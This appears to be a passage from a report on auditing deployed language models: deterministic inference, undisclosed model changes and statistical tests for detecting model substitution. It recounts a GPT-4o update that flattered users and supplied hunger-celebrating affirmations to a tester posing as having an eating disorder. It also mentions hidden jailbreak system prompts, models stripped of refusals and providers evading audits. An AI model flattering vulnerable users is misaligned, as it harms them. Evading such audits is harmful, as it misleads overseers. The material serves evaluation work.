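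*LLM-42* generates tokens the fast way and checks them afterwards. The check recalculates a fixed number of tokens at a time, so the GPU adds in the same order on every run. If a token differs from the recalculated one, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected token. In the researchers' tests, more than half of requests needed no correction. The system checks only requests that require determinism, so the check has almost no effect on other users.

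Qin and colleagues built a serving program called Vosti and used proof-checking software to show that batching and caching cannot change its logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and the program so far runs on only one GPU.

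### Why hosted models rarely run this way

A provider earns more from a GPU that produces more tokens. If deterministic inference cuts throughput by 25%, the provider needs a third more GPUs to serve the same users, and if it cuts throughput by 74%, the provider needs nearly four times as many. Few customers would notice any benefit. Gond and colleagues suggest that the lost throughput may be why providers use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. LMSYS recommends it primarily for debugging and reproducibility, and it is off by default in SGLang, according to the *Deterministic Inference* documentation.

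Batch-invariant kernels make it difficult to serve only some users deterministically, because all requests in a batch go through the same kernels. In a test by Gond and colleagues, requiring a deterministic answer for one request in a batch of eleven slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to about 415 with these kernels, but only to 911 with *LLM-42*. A provider using *LLM-42* could therefore offer auditors deterministic answers without slowing other customers' requests much, at least on a system like the one tested, which served an 8-billion-parameter model.

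Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to build deterministic software. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself. If the serving software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, the model is in effect learning from a slightly different model's answers. Thinking Machines Lab eliminated this difference in one experiment, and according to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model. A developer with such software could run its own safety evaluations deterministically even if it does not offer this option to customers.

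Outside testers of a closed model cannot turn on a deterministic mode. At most, they can set a temperature and a seed through the provider's interface. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that OpenAI, in its 2024 documentation, promised only "mostly consistent" answers for a fixed seed. OpenAI also returned a "system fingerprint", a code meant to help users notice changes on the provider's side. A different fingerprint indicates such a change, but the server may still process two requests with the same fingerprint in different batches. The available settings can vary between providers and models, so testers should check which ones a model accepts before planning an evaluation around them.

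### Does determinism hide harmful answers?

*Stochastic CHAOS*, published in January 2026, argues against making determinism the default for running and testing language models. A dangerous answer with a low probability may never appear in a test that uses greedy decoding, even though users who receive randomly sampled answers will sometimes see it. According to the paper, deterministic safety tests therefore create "an illusion of robustness".

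The study by Angell and colleagues supports this concern, since far more requests received answers judged harmful with repeated sampling than with a single greedy answer.

But this argument applies to greedy decoding, not to deterministic computation. *Stochastic CHAOS* initially distinguishes random sampling from rounding differences, but its experiments treat greedy decoding as the "deterministic inference" that batch-invariant kernels provide. One experiment on language-understanding tasks compares a single greedy answer with the majority of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. Accuracy held up better with sampling when the researchers reworded the questions. For Claude, accuracy on the reworded questions was 85% to 91% of its accuracy on the originals with sampling, and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. The researchers could have run both methods on batch-invariant software. Part of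 the gain may also come from majority voting rather than from sampling itself.

SGLang shows how to combine deterministic computation with random sampling. Ordinary sampling software can give a request different random numbers when its batch changes. SGLang instead computes random noise from the request's own seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. With a suitable kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, this method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. For token i, the total at temperature T is

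zᵢ / T − ln(−ln uᵢ)

where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Take the earlier example, in which "Sorry", "While" and "Sure" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that at temperature 1 the seed gives random numbers of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The totals are then 1.81, 2.03 and 0.37, so the software picks "While". Another seed might give "Sorry", but the same seed always gives "While" as long as the logits are identical.

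A tester can therefore draw 10,000 answers to a prompt with seeds 1 to 10,000 and estimate the probability of a harmful answer as well as with unrecorded random draws. If answer 7,316 is harmful, the tester can reproduce it from its seed. vLLM's documentation includes an example that combines its batch-invariant mode with a seed and a temperature of 0.7.

The rounding differences would be a poor substitute for sampling. They mainly change the answer when two tokens nearly tie, so a harmful continuation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would hardly ever appear at temperature zero, however many times the tester repeated the prompt.

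*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts deterministic modes for debugging, checking that an update has not broken anything, and some scientific audits. But it warns that if public services use them, an attack that works once will work every time. This is true if the service uses greedy decoding. Such a service would also give the same refusal every time, so an attacker would have to reword a refused request rather than just repeat it. With random sampling and a new seed for each request, deterministic kernels make little difference to an attacker.

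### What an auditor gains from exact replay

Exact replay lets an auditor investigate a particular failure. If a model gave dangerous instructions in one run out of 10,000, the auditor can reproduce that answer and then change one thing at a time, such as the system prompt, a filter or the precision of the weights. Any difference in the answer must then come from that change. Without determinism, the answer might have differed anyway, and the auditor would need many runs to tell whether the change had an effect.

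For an auditor to reproduce an evaluation, the developer has to save the prompts, seeds, weights, software version, type and number of GPUs, sampling settings and the exact text sent to the model, including any date the template inserts. If a language model acts as judge, it has to run deterministically too. In tests of agents, the tools must return the same results as before, which deterministic inference cannot ensure for a live website or a program that depends on the time.

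An exact match is not evidence that the original result was right. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returns zeros is deterministic. If the developer used the wrong prompt template, a replay will repeat the mistake and produce the same score.

A match also doesn't make the measured failure rate more precise. In the earlier example with a true failure rate of 3%, the measured rate typically varied by about 0.7 percentage points between runs. A replay with the same seeds gives the same figure, but that figure is just as uncertain. A developer could exploit this by running 20 sets of seeds and publishing only the lowest result, which would be about 1.7% on average. An auditor who replayed that run would get the same result.

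The auditor should therefore choose new seeds to estimate the failure rate and use the developer's seeds only to check the original run. To estimate the risk to users, the auditor also needs prompts like those users send, and the same temperature, system prompt and filters as the public service.

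## How can a deployed model change after it has been tested?

A provider can change almost anything about a deployed model without changing its name. New weights, a different system prompt, a looser filter or a fault in the serving software can all make an earlier safety result out of date. Most public information about such changes comes from providers' own accounts of cases that users had complained about, so changes that nobody noticed are missing from the record.

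### What can change under one name

| Part of the served configuration | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further on users' ratings |
| Precision | It stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 |
| System prompt | It adds an instruction to keep answers short |
| Reasoning effort | It lowers the default amount of reasoning before an answer |
| Sampling defaults | It changes the temperature that applies when the user sets none |
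| Safety filters | It raises the score at which a filter blocks an answer |
| Routing | It sends some requests to servers with different settings |
| Fallback | It lets a smaller model answer when the main one is overloaded |

The failure rate can change substantially even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of test prompts and a filter blocks two-thirds of them, so users see a failure rate of 1%. If the provider relaxes the filter so that it blocks only one-third, the rate doubles to 2%. Sending some requests to a fallback model can have a similar effect. If the main system fails 1% of the time and a fallback model that handles a tenth of requests fails 10% of the time, the overall rate is 1.9%. A tester who ran the evaluation at a quiet hour, when the main system answered everything, would measure 1%.

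### What a model name promises

Providers offer snapshots so that customers can keep using one fixed version of a model. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a documentation page as it stood in October 2025, models with the same snapshot date are "identical across all platforms and do not change". An alias moves to a new snapshot, typically within a week of the snapshot's release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. A two-week evaluation that uses an alias could therefore change models partway through.

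A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in every snapshot name, so claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. Since then, snapshot names have had no date, and claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. At OpenAI, gpt-5.6 is an alias that points to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

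Some model names do not refer to a fixed version. OpenAI offered chatgpt-4o-latest to developers who wanted to try its newest chat improvements, but listed no dated snapshot for the model. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, users asked for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after researchers published results. They did not mind if OpenAI kept the system prompt secret, as long as it stayed the same.

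Developers who move from one model snapshot to the next should expect different behaviour. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* page lists changes in how a model responds to prompts as "backwards-compatible", meaning that existing programs will still run but the answers may differ. OpenAI advises developers to pin a version and write their own evaluations.

A snapshot name rules out a planned change of weights, but it does not guarantee the same behaviour. Faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 changed the answers of several models without any new weights, and they affected some platforms much more than others.

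### A sycophantic update

GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year, OpenAI released five major updates under that name, all focused on personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a test described in the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

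The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered a vulnerable person could pass them. An outsider who reran a standard refusal test would probably have found nothing wrong.

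The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone testing ChatGPT on 23, 26 and 28 April could have tested three configurations under the same name: the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a different system prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

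Before a release, a developer may also run a live comparison in which a small share of users get the candidate model and the rest get the current one. An outside tester whose account is in the first group is testing a model that most users do not have.

### Three serving faults in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the company's serving systems made Claude's answers worse in August 2025.

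The first problem began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced the load between servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Google's cloud service, which offers the same model, misrouted fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

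About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect this many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of encountering the fault. But the requests were not independent, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

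The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The third fault is the most interesting for safety testing because it affected how the software chose tokens. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could even make the method drop the most probable token. An earlier workaround hid the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates).

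Anthropic reports no harmful answers from this fault, but the earlier three-token example shows how it could produce them. At temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.67. If the software drops it, "While" rises to 0.73 and "Sure" to 0.27, and the model can no longer begin with its most likely refusal. Greedy decoding does not prevent this, since Anthropic had found in December 2024 that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero.

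Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual feedback and started investigating only late in the month. On 9 September, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted the company's public notes, which described the first fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September and published its full account five days later.

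The benchmarks and safety evaluations that Anthropic normally uses to check changes did not detect the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another reason may be that too few requests were misrouted to change the overall failure rate much. If misrouted requests failed 6% of the time instead of the usual 3%, the overall rate would have risen only to about 3.5% even in the worst hour, when they made up 16% of the total. With one answer per prompt and no pairing, a tester would need roughly 21,000 answers before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. A test with 500 prompts would almost certainly miss it.

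Anthropic has since said it will continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve its users. Such evaluations would have been a better way to find the routing fault than testing a correctly configured copy of the model.

### Changes in the product around the model

Users noticed a decline again in 2026, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes, none of which affected the API (the interface developers use to send requests directly to the model).

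On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster. A message in the program explained the change and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

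On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a way to save computation when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again at every later step, so the model kept working but increasingly without the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Human and automated code review and several kinds of tests missed the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

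The third change was a line in the system prompt, added on 16 April, that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company withdrew the line on 20 April. A single run before and after the change could easily miss a drop this small, because an agent's score can vary by several points between identical runs.

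In all three cases, the reported harm was to the quality of the work, not safety. But a safety evaluation run through the API would have missed any effect on safety, because it would have tested the same models without the changed product around them.

### One model, one day, two scores

A result on an agent test depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and its task. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

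In the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
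|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by about 3 with the Provider Adapter. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter might conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters, which would be badly wrong for a product built like the Standard harness.

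OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its score on the public version of the puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move, much as the Claude Code bug did. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it reasonably argues that its settings are closer to what people use in ChatGPT.

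Comparisons are misleading when a published score omits the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% score without naming the harness there. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had also made this comparison.

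Safety decisions can depend on this choice. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model completes more than 70% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the harness matters as much on these tasks as it did on the puzzles, the same model could score well below the threshold with one harness and above it with another. A product update that improves the model's memory could then raise its dangerous capabilities without any new training.

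### One set of weights, many vendors

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can serve the model under the same name. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2. After users reported odd benchmark scores, Moonshot began comparing other vendors' versions with its own.

The comparison covers tool calls, which are requests to a program that the model must write in an exact format. The table shows some of the results for 15 November 2025 from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. vLLM and SGLang are the open-source serving programs discussed earlier, and the other rows are companies.

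| Served by | Tool calls attempted | Share in the correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100 |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100 |
| Infinigence | 1,257 | 100 |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0 |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1 |
| Volc | 1,330 | 72.9 |

Sampling randomness cannot explain a gap of at least 24 points when each had over 1,200 calls. The prompt template caused at least part of the problem with vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to download versions of Kimi K2 with a corrected template.

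Moonshot AI later gave a fuller account in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Many of the odd scores came from wrong sampling settings, so its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. But Moonshot also found "widespread" differences between its service and those of other vendors. It competes with these vendors and uses its own service as the standard, so independent measurements would be more convincing. Still, it publishes most of its tests, and anyone can repeat them.

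None of Moonshot's tests measures refusals, so a vendor could pass them all and still serve a model with weaker safeguards. Faulty serving can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a simulated cyberattack requires ten tool calls in a row and the model always chooses the right ones. If faulty serving leaves only 75% of calls correctly formatted and the agent cannot retry, it completes the attack about 6% of the time. The same weights would be much more dangerous if someone served them properly.

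### Does compression weaken safety?

Developers often compress a model's weights before deployment, a step called quantization. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 18 at 5.2 bits. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested whether this changes a model's safety. He used several compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and measured how many bits per weight each one really had. (Names can mislead here too, since a version sold as "2-bit" had 2.8.)

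The tests included harmful requests, multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and open-ended requests in eight languages. In one open-ended request, a user asks for advice about tenants who are behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. The model may generalise about either group even though the request does not call for it. Two language models judged the open-ended answers: Claude Sonnet 5, from a different developer, and Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the model under test.

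| Measure (%) | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Open-ended answers with stereotypes, Claude as judge | Not tested | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Open-ended answers with stereotypes, Qwen as judge | Not tested | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

The refusal and multiple-choice tests would have suggested that nothing was wrong, but Claude found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of the open-ended answers, which is good evidence that the standard tests miss something. The result is not evidence that compression caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the uncompressed model, which may have produced just as many. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of 23 models in ten languages, notes that a version of Claude Opus scored 99.7% on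 the same kind of multiple-choice test and that such models may still show bias in open-ended writing.

It is also unclear whether stronger compression makes the problem worse. Qwen's figures nearly double between 5.2 and 1.1 bits, but Claude's are roughly flat, so Ferrara treats the trend as provisional. Claude's labels are probably more reliable. In a smaller check, they matched those of a third judge, from Google, on 85% of answers, while Qwen's labels were unrelated to those of either. On a second set of open-ended prompts, however, Qwen and Claude both found more bias at 2.8 bits than at 5.2, and Claude's figure rose from 13.5% to 23.0%. With about 960 answers at each level, that rise is unlikely to be due to chance, so compression may increase some kinds of bias and not others.

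Ferrara's explanation for the stable refusals resembles the earlier account of rounding, except that compression causes the small shifts in the logits. If the unbiased continuation leads by a margin m and the typical shift is σ, the chance that compression reverses the order is

Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Removing one bit doubles σ. With σ at 0.5, a margin of 3 is practically safe, but a margin of 0.5 reverses 16% of the time. With one bit fewer, these chances become 0.13% and 31%. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests by a wide margin, according to Ferrara, but does not directly teach them to avoid stereotypes in ordinary advice.

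This is a plausible explanation of why refusals persist after compression, but it also predicts that stereotypes should become more common with every bit removed, which does not fit Claude's flat figures on the main test. Even multiple-choice results can change under compression. In an earlier study by Rath and Maliakkal, cited by Ferrara, compression to three bits turned 6% to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers into stereotypical ones.

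In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), an article about these results, Ferrara argues that a safety evaluation is valid only for the version that was tested, and that published results should state that version's numerical precision. The recommendation is sensible even if compression turns out to have little effect on bias, because without that information nobody can tell whether the tested model and the deployed one differ.

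### Why providers change a model

Many changes make a model cheaper or faster to run. Compression saves memory, the approximate method in Anthropic's software saved time, and the lower default effort in Claude Code made users wait less. Anthropic states that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. The published cases are consistent with this, since Anthropic intended two of the three changes to Claude Code to save time or computation without making the model noticeably worse, and the third to make it less wordy. But an outsider who sees a model's answers get worse can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault or a deliberate saving.

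Competition adds to the pressure. Moonshot AI observes that customers often choose a vendor by speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy. A vendor can therefore win business by cutting costs in ways customers don't notice and charging less. Competition for users' approval can cause other problems, as it did at OpenAI, where people who tried the sycophantic model liked it.

Other changes are urgent repairs. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt within hours of deciding that the model was too sycophantic. Waiting a week for a full set of safety tests would have left users with the faulty version for that long.

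The main argument against requiring providers to freeze a model once someone has tested it is that a frozen model keeps its faults. If an attacker finds a new way around the safety training, the provider needs to retrain the model or adjust the filters, and a customer who stays on an old snapshot may not get the new training. If OpenAI had been required to keep the April update unchanged, the evaluation would have remained valid, but users would have been left with a model that nobody should have been using.

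Providers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping a tested snapshot available to auditors while they update the public version. Auditors can then rerun the old test on the snapshot and compare the two versions on the same prompts. They still need to know when the public version has changed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations.

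## Can outsiders tell from its answers that a model has been replaced?

An outsider can often tell from a few hundred answers that a provider has replaced a model with a clearly different one. It is much harder to detect a replacement that is a lightly compressed copy of the original model or that answers only a small share of requests. An outsider can also wrongly accuse an honest provider, because an ordinary change of settings can alter the answers more than some model replacements do.

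Asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models' answers gave at best their family name and developer, and rarely stated correctly their size or whether they were compressed. A line in the system prompt could also make a model's answers name a different model. Writing style is also a limited guide. Programs trained to recognise it had earlier told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues trained such programs to distinguish four models' answers from those of compressed copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

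A more sensitive approach is a hypothesis test. The tester collects reference answers from the claimed model and answers to the same prompts from the service. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the distribution of the claimed model's answers (P) is the same as the distribution of the service's answers (Q). The tester rejects it if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. The false-alarm rate, usually set at 5%, is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when P and Q are the same, and the power is the chance of rejecting it when they differ.

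### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the gap between the two sets with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is based on a similarity score k for any two answers to the same prompt. In their preferred version, k is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. For one prompt,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

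where y and y′ are two answers from the claimed model, z and z′ are two from the service, and E means the average over random draws. If P and Q are the same, an answer from one side resembles an answer from the other as much as it resembles its own side, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose each answer is a single token from the earlier three-token example, and the claimed model runs at temperature 1 while the service runs at temperature 0.5. Two answers from the claimed model match 51% of the time, two from the service 77%, and one from each 61%. The MMD is 0.51 + 0.77 − 2 × 0.61, or 0.06.

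With a limited number of answers, the estimated MMD is rarely zero even if nothing has changed. To find out how large it gets by chance, the tester pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of these splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

The tester needs only text from the service. The reference sample can come from published weights or from the same service at an earlier date, but both samples must be generated with the same sampling settings.

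Gao and colleagues tried the test on known changes to five open models, using 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the median power was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). The test rarely detected the switch from FP32 to FP16, so small rounding differences should seldom trigger it. It could also detect further training. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the power was already above 50%, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were not.

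They then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and 11 failed. If all 31 had matched the published weights, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two failures. Some of those that failed were further from the published weights than an entirely different model would have been. However, a failure does not show why a service differs.

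### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The tester needs the claimed model's weights to generate 100 answers to the same prompt locally. Each token in an answer is then ranked by how likely it was under the claimed model, with rank 1 for the most likely token, rank 2 for the next and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.

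The tester now finds where the service's answer falls among the local ones:

r = (L + U × E) / m

Here L is the number of local answers with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, m is the total number of local answers (100), and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 80 local answers score lower, 10 score the same and U is 0.5, then r is 0.85.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local answers, so over many prompts the values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to choose tokens to which the claimed model assigns lower, or higher, probability, so the values cluster at one end. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven the values are.

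To compare this with the MMD test, Zhu and colleagues allowed each method 100 requests to the service. They varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from none to all and averaged the power over these shares. An average power near 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate.

| Change to the claimed model | Rank-based test, average power (%) | MMD test, average power (%) |
|---|---|---|
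| Llama 3.2 3B, compressed to 4 bits | 64 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 59 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, compressed to 4 bits | 39 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, compressed to 8 bits | 13 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B, compressed to 8 bits | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, compressed to 8 bits | 5 | 4 |
| Hidden jailbreak in the system prompt (six cases) | 86 to 90 | 75 to 82 |

Both tests were good at detecting a hidden system prompt meant to weaken the model's safety training, although the test prompts came from ordinary conversations. Neither reliably detected compression to 8 bits.

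The rank-based test also raised few false alarms when the same model ran on a different type of GPU, flagging it in 6% to 9% of trials. On one commercial service, the MMD test raised an alarm every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials. The rank-based test had flagged it in 19% of trials even without this correction.

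### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can save money and attract less notice by diverting only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the claimed model gives harmful answers to 2% of safety prompts and the substitute to 20%. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the observed failure rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The rate has nearly doubled, but the gap to be detected is only 1.8 percentage points. For 80% power at the 5% level, a tester who compares two failure rates f₁ and f₂ needs about

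n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

answers from each side, or about 1,360 here. The table shows how quickly this number grows as the provider diverts fewer requests.

| Requests diverted | Observed failure rate | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 44 |
| 50% | 11% | 114 |
| 25% | 6.5% | 312 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 1,360 |
| 5% | 2.9% | 4,630 |
| 1% | 2.2% | 99,000 |

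When only a small share of answers come from the substitute model, halving that share roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. The MMD falls with the square of that share, so if a tenth of answers come from the substitute, the MMD is a hundredth of what it would be if they all did.

Comparing whole texts can still be more efficient than comparing failure rates, because every answer contributes information, not only the few harmful ones. But a difference in text doesn't necessarily matter for safety, since a substitute might write quite differently and still refuse harmful requests just as reliably.

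Cai and colleagues point out that a provider who expects a test could make detection harder by recognising well-known test prompts and answering only those with the genuine model. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because anyone can download the popular sets of harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by using prompts from real conversations and sending each only once, but they did not test their method against a provider who knew how it worked. A test without any harmful requests will also miss a service that handles those requests differently from the rest.

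### How an honest provider fails the test

The tests so far compare the service with the claimed model in a single configuration. But an honest provider may run the same weights at another temperature, add a system prompt or switch off reasoning. P and Q then differ, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the provider has replaced the model.

Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely. In the three-token example, the claimed model begins with "Sorry" 66.5% of the time at temperature 1. Suppose an honest provider runs it at 0.9, which raises the rate to 69.6%. A test comparing the two rates would flag the provider about 7% of the time with 100 answers from each side, and more than 99% of the time with 10,000 from each.

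In *CertClaim* (November 2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens with coding agents, where the provider controls many settings that a developer using an ordinary API would choose. They ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest provider might reasonably use, including the model developer's recommended sampling settings, reasoning switched on or off, added system prompts and official 8-bit weights. They then applied six existing methods, including the MMD test and the rank-based test.

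Every method wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. Across all nine configurations, the false-positive rate ranged from 19% to 70%, depending on the method. When the provider had switched reasoning off, the MMD test and the rank-based test flagged the service every time.

The same happened with evidence that Lu and colleagues designed themselves, such as how often the agent ran tests and how much it wrote per step. When they compared the service only with the default configuration, this evidence led to a false accusation in 68.6% of honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B. Across six settings with open models, increasing the data from one batch of coding tasks to four raised the average false-accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

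Tolerating small differences and rejecting only large ones fails because some honest changes have larger effects than dishonest ones. The researchers measured how far the agent's behaviour moved from the default, in units of its normal variation. Three authorised configurations moved it by 4.6 to 13.5 units, while three altered versions of the model, including one with its refusals removed, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. A tolerance wide enough to pass every honest configuration would have passed all three altered versions.

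Removing refusals had a small effect because models rarely refuse ordinary programming tasks. A tester who sent harmful requests would probably see a large difference. But the result shows that an agent can work almost exactly as before after losing its safety training, so testers can learn little about its safeguards by checking its normal behaviour.

### Counting the answers that do not fit

A change of settings usually shifts all the answers a little, whereas sending a tenth of requests to another model leaves most answers unchanged and produces a few that look out of place. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) uses this difference to detect partial substitution without accusing honest providers.

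They use the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token with probability p is −ln p. In the three-token example at temperature 1, it is 0.41 for "Sorry", 1.41 for "While" and 2.41 for "Sure". On average the model's own choices have a surprisal of 0.83, so "Sorry" is less surprising than average and "Sure" much more. For a whole answer, the score is

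z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal expected at that step and σₜ² is its variance. Answers from the claimed model should have scores around 0, and scores above 3 should be rare.

These scores depend on the temperature, which the tester may not know. The tester therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the whole batch's scores closest to zero. This corrects for most of the shift that the provider's settings cause. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3.

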